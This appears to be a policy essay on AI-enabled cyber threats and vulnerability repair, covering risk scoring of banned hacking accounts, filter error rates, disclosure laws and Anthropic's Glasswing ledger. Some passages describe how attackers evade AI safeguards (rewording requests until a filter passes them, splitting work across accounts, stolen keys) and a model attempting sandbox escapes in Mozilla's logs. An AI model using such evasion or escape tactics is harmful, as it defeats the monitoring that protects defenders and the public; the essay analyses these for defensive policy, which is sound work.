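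Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. They gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the user's apparent intent and skill, the model's contribution, and the actual or possible harm. Some obvious warning signs were poor guides to risk. The correlation between the user's technical skill and the rest of the score was only 0.28 (1 would be perfect), and between the number of attack techniques and risk it was 0.27. Users of the chat window were about as risky as users of coding tools.

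The espionage group scored 100 but used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts did. It stood out because it had built a system that let the model carry out successive stages of an attack with little supervision. The single technique that best indicated high risk was lateral movement, or moving from one machine to another inside a network. The 54 accounts that used AI for this averaged 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts.

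These findings help an investigator decide which attackers to deal with first. They are less useful for telling attackers from defenders, because Anthropic had already banned every account in the study. A hired red team also moves between machines and may run a long automated operation with the owner's agreement. To measure how often behavioural monitoring wrongly flags legitimate testers as attackers, the researchers would need to score a comparable group of those testers.

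Monitoring also takes time, and the attack may succeed in the meantime. An attacker can spread the work over several accounts or companies so that nobody has the whole record. Someone with a stolen key starts with its owner's good reputation, although a sudden change in the account's activity may reveal the theft.

Guru and colleagues say that Anthropic now blocks plainly prohibited requests and sends riskier dual-use work through its verification programme. Checking both requests and identity makes sense, because someone using a stolen account may pass the identity check but still behave oddly.

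### What error rates mean for a million requests

A filter that sounds accurate can still block far more defenders than attackers, because there are so many more defenders. Suppose an AI company receives one million security requests, of which one in a thousand is malicious, and its filter catches 99% of the malicious requests and wrongly blocks 5% of the rest. The filter would block 990 malicious requests and 49,950 legitimate ones. If the company ran the same filter on a million requests from vetted customers, of which only one in 100,000 is malicious, it would block about 10 malicious requests and 50,000 legitimate ones.

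| | Open to everyone | Vetted customers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Malicious requests | 1,000 | 10 |
| Malicious requests blocked | 990 | about 10 |
| Legitimate requests | 999,000 | 999,990 |
| Legitimate requests blocked | 49,950 | about 50,000 |
| Legitimate requests blocked for each malicious one | about 50 | about 5,000 |

In the open group, about 98% of the blocked requests are legitimate. The filter might still be justified, since one successful attack can do far more harm than 50 mistaken blocks. It would be much harder to justify 5,000 mistaken blocks for each attack.

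Vetting therefore gives the company a reason to loosen the filter. Suppose a gentler version catches only 90% of malicious requests but wrongly blocks just 0.1% of legitimate ones. In either group, the company would make about 49,000 fewer mistaken blocks. With the open group, 90 more malicious requests would get through, but with vetted customers it would be about one more. (If an impostor does get in, though, that one request may go to a much more capable model.)

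The 99% figure also overstates the filter's effectiveness, because attackers can try again. If each rewording had an independent 1% chance of getting past, an attacker who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, and a run of 99 blocked requests should alert the company. A filter that checks each request without keeping a record of earlier ones can't detect that pattern.

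### Tests that a statute could use

Legislators can choose from three tests that don't require knowing the user's intent: what the tool's maker designed it for, what the provider knew about its customer, and whether the target's owner gave permission. All three already appear in criminal law, but they differ in how much anyone can check before the tool runs.

The purpose a tool was designed for is the easiest thing to check early, because officials can examine the tool's features, instructions and advertising before anyone uses it. As in export law, this test works much better for specialised tools than for general-purpose models.

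A provider usually learns that a customer is an attacker only after accepting them. It may know nothing about a new customer until a victim complains or its own monitoring raises an alarm. A statute can require the provider to investigate at that point and cut off a customer it knows to be attacking people. Punishing the provider for failing to guess earlier would encourage it to refuse more requests, and the closed models in the *CyberDualEval* tests already refuse many safe ones.

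**Permission** works best as a test in court. A provider can check it beforehand only if the target is a live system and its owner cooperates. A statute could reasonably require proof that the user controls the target before an AI agent attacks a hospital or a power company over the internet, but this requirement would make no sense for someone reading source code, who has no owner to ask.

When a request arrives, nobody can check what the user intends or will later do with the answer. Sometimes a provider can't check even a plain fact, as Anthropic found with its users' nationality in June. If a rule depends on something the provider can't check, the provider has to ignore the rule or refuse everyone.

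A statute can instead regulate how providers handle the uncertainty. It could require them to test their filters on both attacks and legitimate defensive work, and to publish both error rates. It could also let incident response teams register in advance, so that a company in Hugging Face's position wouldn't have to prove that it was a defender during an attack. Registration would need to rely on something an intruder can't copy, such as a physical security key, because an intruder in a company's network may also have the passwords to its AI account.

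## Whether finding more flaws leads to fixing more flaws

Even a filter that never mistook an attacker for a defender would do little good if defenders couldn't fix the flaws they found. When the five volunteers find an overflow in the document library before they release a new version, they correct it and no attacker can use it. If hospitals already run the flawed version, the discovery protects nobody until someone writes a patch and the hospitals install it. In the meantime, the bug report could leak, or a criminal with a similar model could find the same flaw.

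Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, takes an optimistic view in *The zero-days are numbered*. It argues that bugs that people can find but machines can't favour attackers, who can spend months of expensive work on a single one. If AI makes all of them cheap to find, that advantage shrinks. Mozilla also hadn't seen Claude Mythos Preview find any bug that an elite human researcher couldn't have found, so it doesn't expect new models to find entirely new kinds of bug. The argument is persuasive for an organisation that can fix bugs about as fast as it finds them.

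### Where reports get stuck

Before a flaw can be fixed, someone has to check that it is real. Anthropic (2026) reports that by 2 November 2026 its models had produced 37,966 candidate flaws in open-source software, and the outside security firms it hired had reviewed 6,376 of them. The firms confirmed 94.2% of those they reviewed, but that figure includes duplicates and bugs that the maintainers are unlikely to fix. Severity is harder to judge. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) reports that where both ratings were public, Claude had rated 91.5% of flaws high or critical and the maintainers 51.3%.

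The next step is to report the flaws to maintainers. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), in May the company hadn't yet reported 827 confirmed flaws of high or critical severity, and some maintainers had asked it to slow down. Delay can also make reports redundant. Garrity found 18 cases in which maintainers had already patched the flaw by the time Anthropic reported it.

*Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Anthropic now lets projects ask for unchecked findings and has sent out nearly 5,000, which leaves the checking to the maintainers. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used download tool curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 covered in his published results, 19 weren't vulnerabilities, six were of low severity, and nine had not yet been assessed. Since late October, curl has required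 reports of low and medium severity to be filed publicly, which saves work but also lets attackers read them.

Writing a patch takes time even when everyone agrees about the flaw. Anthropic said in May that serious bugs found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average. That average presumably leaves out bugs that were still unpatched, and maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious bugs Anthropic had reported. Companies fixing their own code were much faster, and used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. But paid developers also fall behind. *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'* (Matthews, 2026) describes a security firm that found dozens of flaws in software for connecting AI assistants to other systems. The five flaws the firm had made public had fixes, but many of those it had reported privately did not.

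Finally, users have to install the patch. The phone maker must build the new version of the document library into its own software and then get its customers to update. Moody's found that exploited vulnerabilities typically take three months to patch, according to an October headline in Infosecurity Magazine.

### Results from Firefox, Linux and DARPA's contest

Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 after testing it with Mythos Preview. Earlier work with Claude Opus 4.6 had found 22 in Firefox 148, according to Stokel-Walker. The 271 fixes are better evidence than a count of findings, but nobody knows how many flaws remain.

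Mozilla's progress depended on more than a better model. Its *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) reports that earlier experiments with GPT-4 and Sonnet 3.5 produced too many false positives to be practical. Mozilla built a pipeline around the newer models. It had also changed Firefox's design to block a whole family of sandbox escapes, a kind of change that protects against flaws nobody has found yet. Its logs later showed the model attempting such escapes many times and failing.

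GPT-6 Cyber helped find 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox, according to The Hacker News' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber After AI Helps Find 81 Firefox Flaws* (2026). OpenAI sent Mozilla reproducible tests and suggested fixes along with the reports. Mozilla rated all 81 flaws as high severity and soon began releasing fixes, according to Bot Mutiny, which does not say how many are finished. OpenAI also sent the Linux kernel's developers 304 critical findings with suggested fixes, according to InternetUA's *OpenAI представила GPT-6 Cyber* (2026).

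The AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by the American defence research agency DARPA, tested automatic repair. In the final in August 2025, seven teams' systems searched real open-source programs in which the organisers had planted flaws. Together they found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43 of those (80%). They also found 18 real flaws that were already in the programs, and supplied 11 patches for them. AI could therefore already write many patches by then, but the contest couldn't test whether busy maintainers would review them and hospitals would install them.

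### What Anthropic's ledger can show

Anthropic publishes a ledger of the open-source flaws it has reported or plans to report. Each entry begins as a hash, a digital fingerprint that lets outsiders later check that Anthropic hasn't changed the details. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), also by Garrity, counts 217 of the 7,349 entries as fixed. According to Poireault, another 4,866 had gone to maintainers and 193 had not yet been sent. Nearly all the rest were duplicates or withdrawn.

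The 217 fixes are about 4% of the 5,276 entries that remain after removing duplicates and withdrawals. Critics divide by all 37,966 candidates and get about 0.6%, but that isn't a fair measure of repair because nobody can fix a flaw they haven't heard about, and many of the candidates may not be real.

Anthropic's own dashboard lists more fixes, 629. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) explains that the dashboard counts every reported flaw for which the maintainers have released a fix, even if they never answered the report, while VulnCheck counted only entries labelled "fixed" in the ledger. The choice of method greatly affects the trend. Between early September and November, the ledger gained only 15 fixes, which Garrity took as a sign that repair had stalled, but the dashboard gained 208.

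The table uses the dashboard's figures. The May numbers come from Anthropic, Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, and The Next Web.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Candidate flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |
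| Reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Maintainers are patching more flaws than before, but the number of open reports has still tripled. More than half of the reported flaws seem to have entered the ledger since early September, so many maintainers have had less than the 90 days that Anthropic's policy allowed them. The comparison is also slightly rough because Anthropic has since stopped counting duplicates among its reports, as its *About this dashboard* (2026) explains.

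The ledger can't show how well Glasswing as a whole is working, because it leaves out what partners such as Microsoft and Cisco fix in their own products. It also can't show how many users have installed a patch. An open entry could be a trivial bug that the maintainers have sensibly put off or a serious one they haven't had time to read.

Garrity adds that attackers have exploited only two of the 442 published flaws he credits to Anthropic, and doubts the rest are much use to them. But successful private disclosure would also keep the number of exploited flaws low. Both sides have a commercial interest, since VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and Anthropic sells a code scanner.

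KIberblick's publisher runs a much smaller AI search. It has reported 120 flaws in 15 projects and says maintainers have fixed 80% of them. It checks every finding and attaches evidence before reporting it. Fifteen projects are too few to prove much, but the result fits curl's experience that unchecked reports waste maintainers' time.

### What a six-month head start is worth

Suppose vetted defenders get a new model six months before anyone can download an equally good one, and it can find 1,000 flaws in the software that hospitals use. A six-month gap is plausible. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, and open-weight models have recently trailed closed ones by 4 to 7 months.

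Suppose there are 1,000 flaws and attackers catch up after six months. If defenders fix 5% of the remaining flaws each month, 950 are left after one month, about 902 after two and 735 after six, so they have fixed about 26% by the time attackers catch up. If they fix 20% a month, 262 are left after six months and they have fixed about 74%. The share fixed after n months is 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ, where r is the fraction of remaining flaws fixed each month.

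These figures are lower once installation time is included. If hospitals take two months to install a patch, only patches released in the first four months protect them in time, so the share falls to 19% in the slow case and 59% in the fast one.

Doubling the slow repair rate to 10% would close about 47% of the flaws in six months. Keeping the rate at 5% and doubling the head start to a year would close about 46%. Paying for repairs can therefore protect hospitals about as well as holding a model back for another six months, without denying anyone the model.

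Anthropic's figures allow a very rough estimate of the real rate in open-source software. Maintainers patched 208 flaws in about two months, while the number of open reports grew from roughly 1,900 to 4,500. They therefore fixed somewhere between 2% and 6% of open reports a month, which is close to the slow case. Counting unreported flaws would lower the rate. Mozilla evidently does much better. The calculation treats all flaws as equally dangerous. Defenders who fix the worst ones first will get more protection than the percentages indicate, although an attacker may need only one of the remaining flaws.

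### Deadlines and reporting laws

A finder who threatens to publish a flaw puts pressure on a slow vendor. For reports made from 1 January 2027, Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* cuts the usual disclosure deadline from 90 days to 30 for high and critical flaws and to 45 for others. Maintainers who are making progress can get another 14 days. Anthropic also says it will agree on a manageable pace with a project before sending it large numbers of reports, and will include a suggested patch where it can. The shorter deadline makes sense if attackers will soon find the same flaws anyway, but details could be published before a small volunteer team with a full queue can finish a patch.

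Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required makers of software and connected devices to report any vulnerability in their products that they know attackers are exploiting. They must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. The reports go to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. A flaw that an AI system has found but nobody has exploited doesn't trigger this duty, so the rule doesn't apply to most of Anthropic's backlog.

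The duties that start in December 2027 should help more. Manufacturers will have to fix vulnerabilities throughout a product's support period, normally at least five years. A manufacturer that finds a flaw in an open-source component must tell its maintainers and share any fix it has written. So the phone maker could no longer quietly repair its own copy of the document library. Most of the Act's duties wouldn't apply to the volunteers, since they don't sell the library.

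China requires much earlier reporting. Since September 2021, companies that supply network products there have had to report vulnerabilities to the industry ministry within 48 hours of learning about them, whether or not anyone is exploiting them. Few vendors can write a patch that quickly, so the government learns about many flaws before they are fixed. The rules also prohibit researchers from giving unpublished details to foreign organisations other than the product's maker.

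In a 2023 report for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso traced how these reports reach bodies linked to China's main civilian intelligence service. Microsoft had suggested in 2022 that the rule probably helped to explain why Chinese state hackers were using more zero-days. Neither they nor Microsoft could follow a particular flaw from a mandatory report to an attack, but the incentive to exploit reported flaws is obvious. AI makes this more worrying because a rule that once collected a few flaws from each vendor could now collect hundreds.

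### Gold Eagle

The American approach is voluntary. The executive order of 2 June also called for a clearinghouse to coordinate repairs of flaws found with AI. The White House launched one, called Gold Eagle, in late July. K&L Gates (2026) calls it the first significant operational step under that part of the order. The Treasury houses it, with support from the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security and CISA, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*.

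Anyone can report a flaw, even anonymously, through a web platform that Carnegie Mellon University helps run. The law firm Steptoe says that Gold Eagle handles triage and mitigation, and that the platform then publishes the flaw and the suggested remedy. The timing of publication matters because a hospital needs the patch before attackers get the description.

A clearinghouse could save maintainers from reading many duplicate reports, but it wouldn't fix the flaws. Anthropic marked 1,654 ledger entries as duplicates of its own findings, and several companies scanning the same code will produce many more. *Policy Pulse* describes an industry project, Akrites, that comes closer to fixing flaws by giving critical open-source projects a shared response team. Anthropic, a founding member, has also given $4 million to open-source security organisations and announced another $35 million in credits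 for using Claude, according to its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*. The credits can pay for a model to draft a patch, but not for a volunteer's time to review it.

The worry about China, that the government could use reported flaws for hacking, also applies to Gold Eagle, though less strongly because reporting is voluntary. The Pentagon is involved, and its National Security Agency once kept EternalBlue secret for its own use. Companies would have more reason to report flaws if a statute barred the government from using Gold Eagle's reports for hacking.

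### Repair as a condition of access

It seems reasonable to ask organisations with vetted access to use their head start to get flaws fixed. Otherwise, a bank that finds a flaw in the document library could protect its own systems and tell nobody, leaving the hospitals exposed.

But a bare duty to disclose could make the backlog worse. If 200 organisations each sent the volunteers ten unchecked reports, the volunteers would have 2,000 to read. The duty should cover only flaws the customer has confirmed, and each report should include a proof of concept. The duty could also require large companies to offer a tested patch or pay someone to write one. That would go only a little further than what the EU will require of manufacturers from 2027. A small hospital shouldn't have to repair other people's code to defend its own network.

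Confidential work needs different treatment. A hired tester who finds a flaw in a client's private website should report it to the client, who can fix it without telling anyone else. If the flaw is in a product that other people use, the contract should let the tester tell the product's maker too.

Providers could enforce a duty to report flaws fairly well, because they can often see in their logs when a model has confirmed one. They could ask the customer after 30 days whether it had reported the flaw, and withdraw access from customers who repeatedly failed to. Reading the logs this way would give the provider a list of its customers' unpatched flaws, which it would have to guard as carefully as the model.

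Governments are the most difficult customers because an intelligence agency may want the model in order to find flaws it can leave unfixed and exploit. If a provider exempts such an agency from the duty to disclose, the provider should say so publicly, since other defenders may be relying on software whose flaws the agency has chosen not to report.
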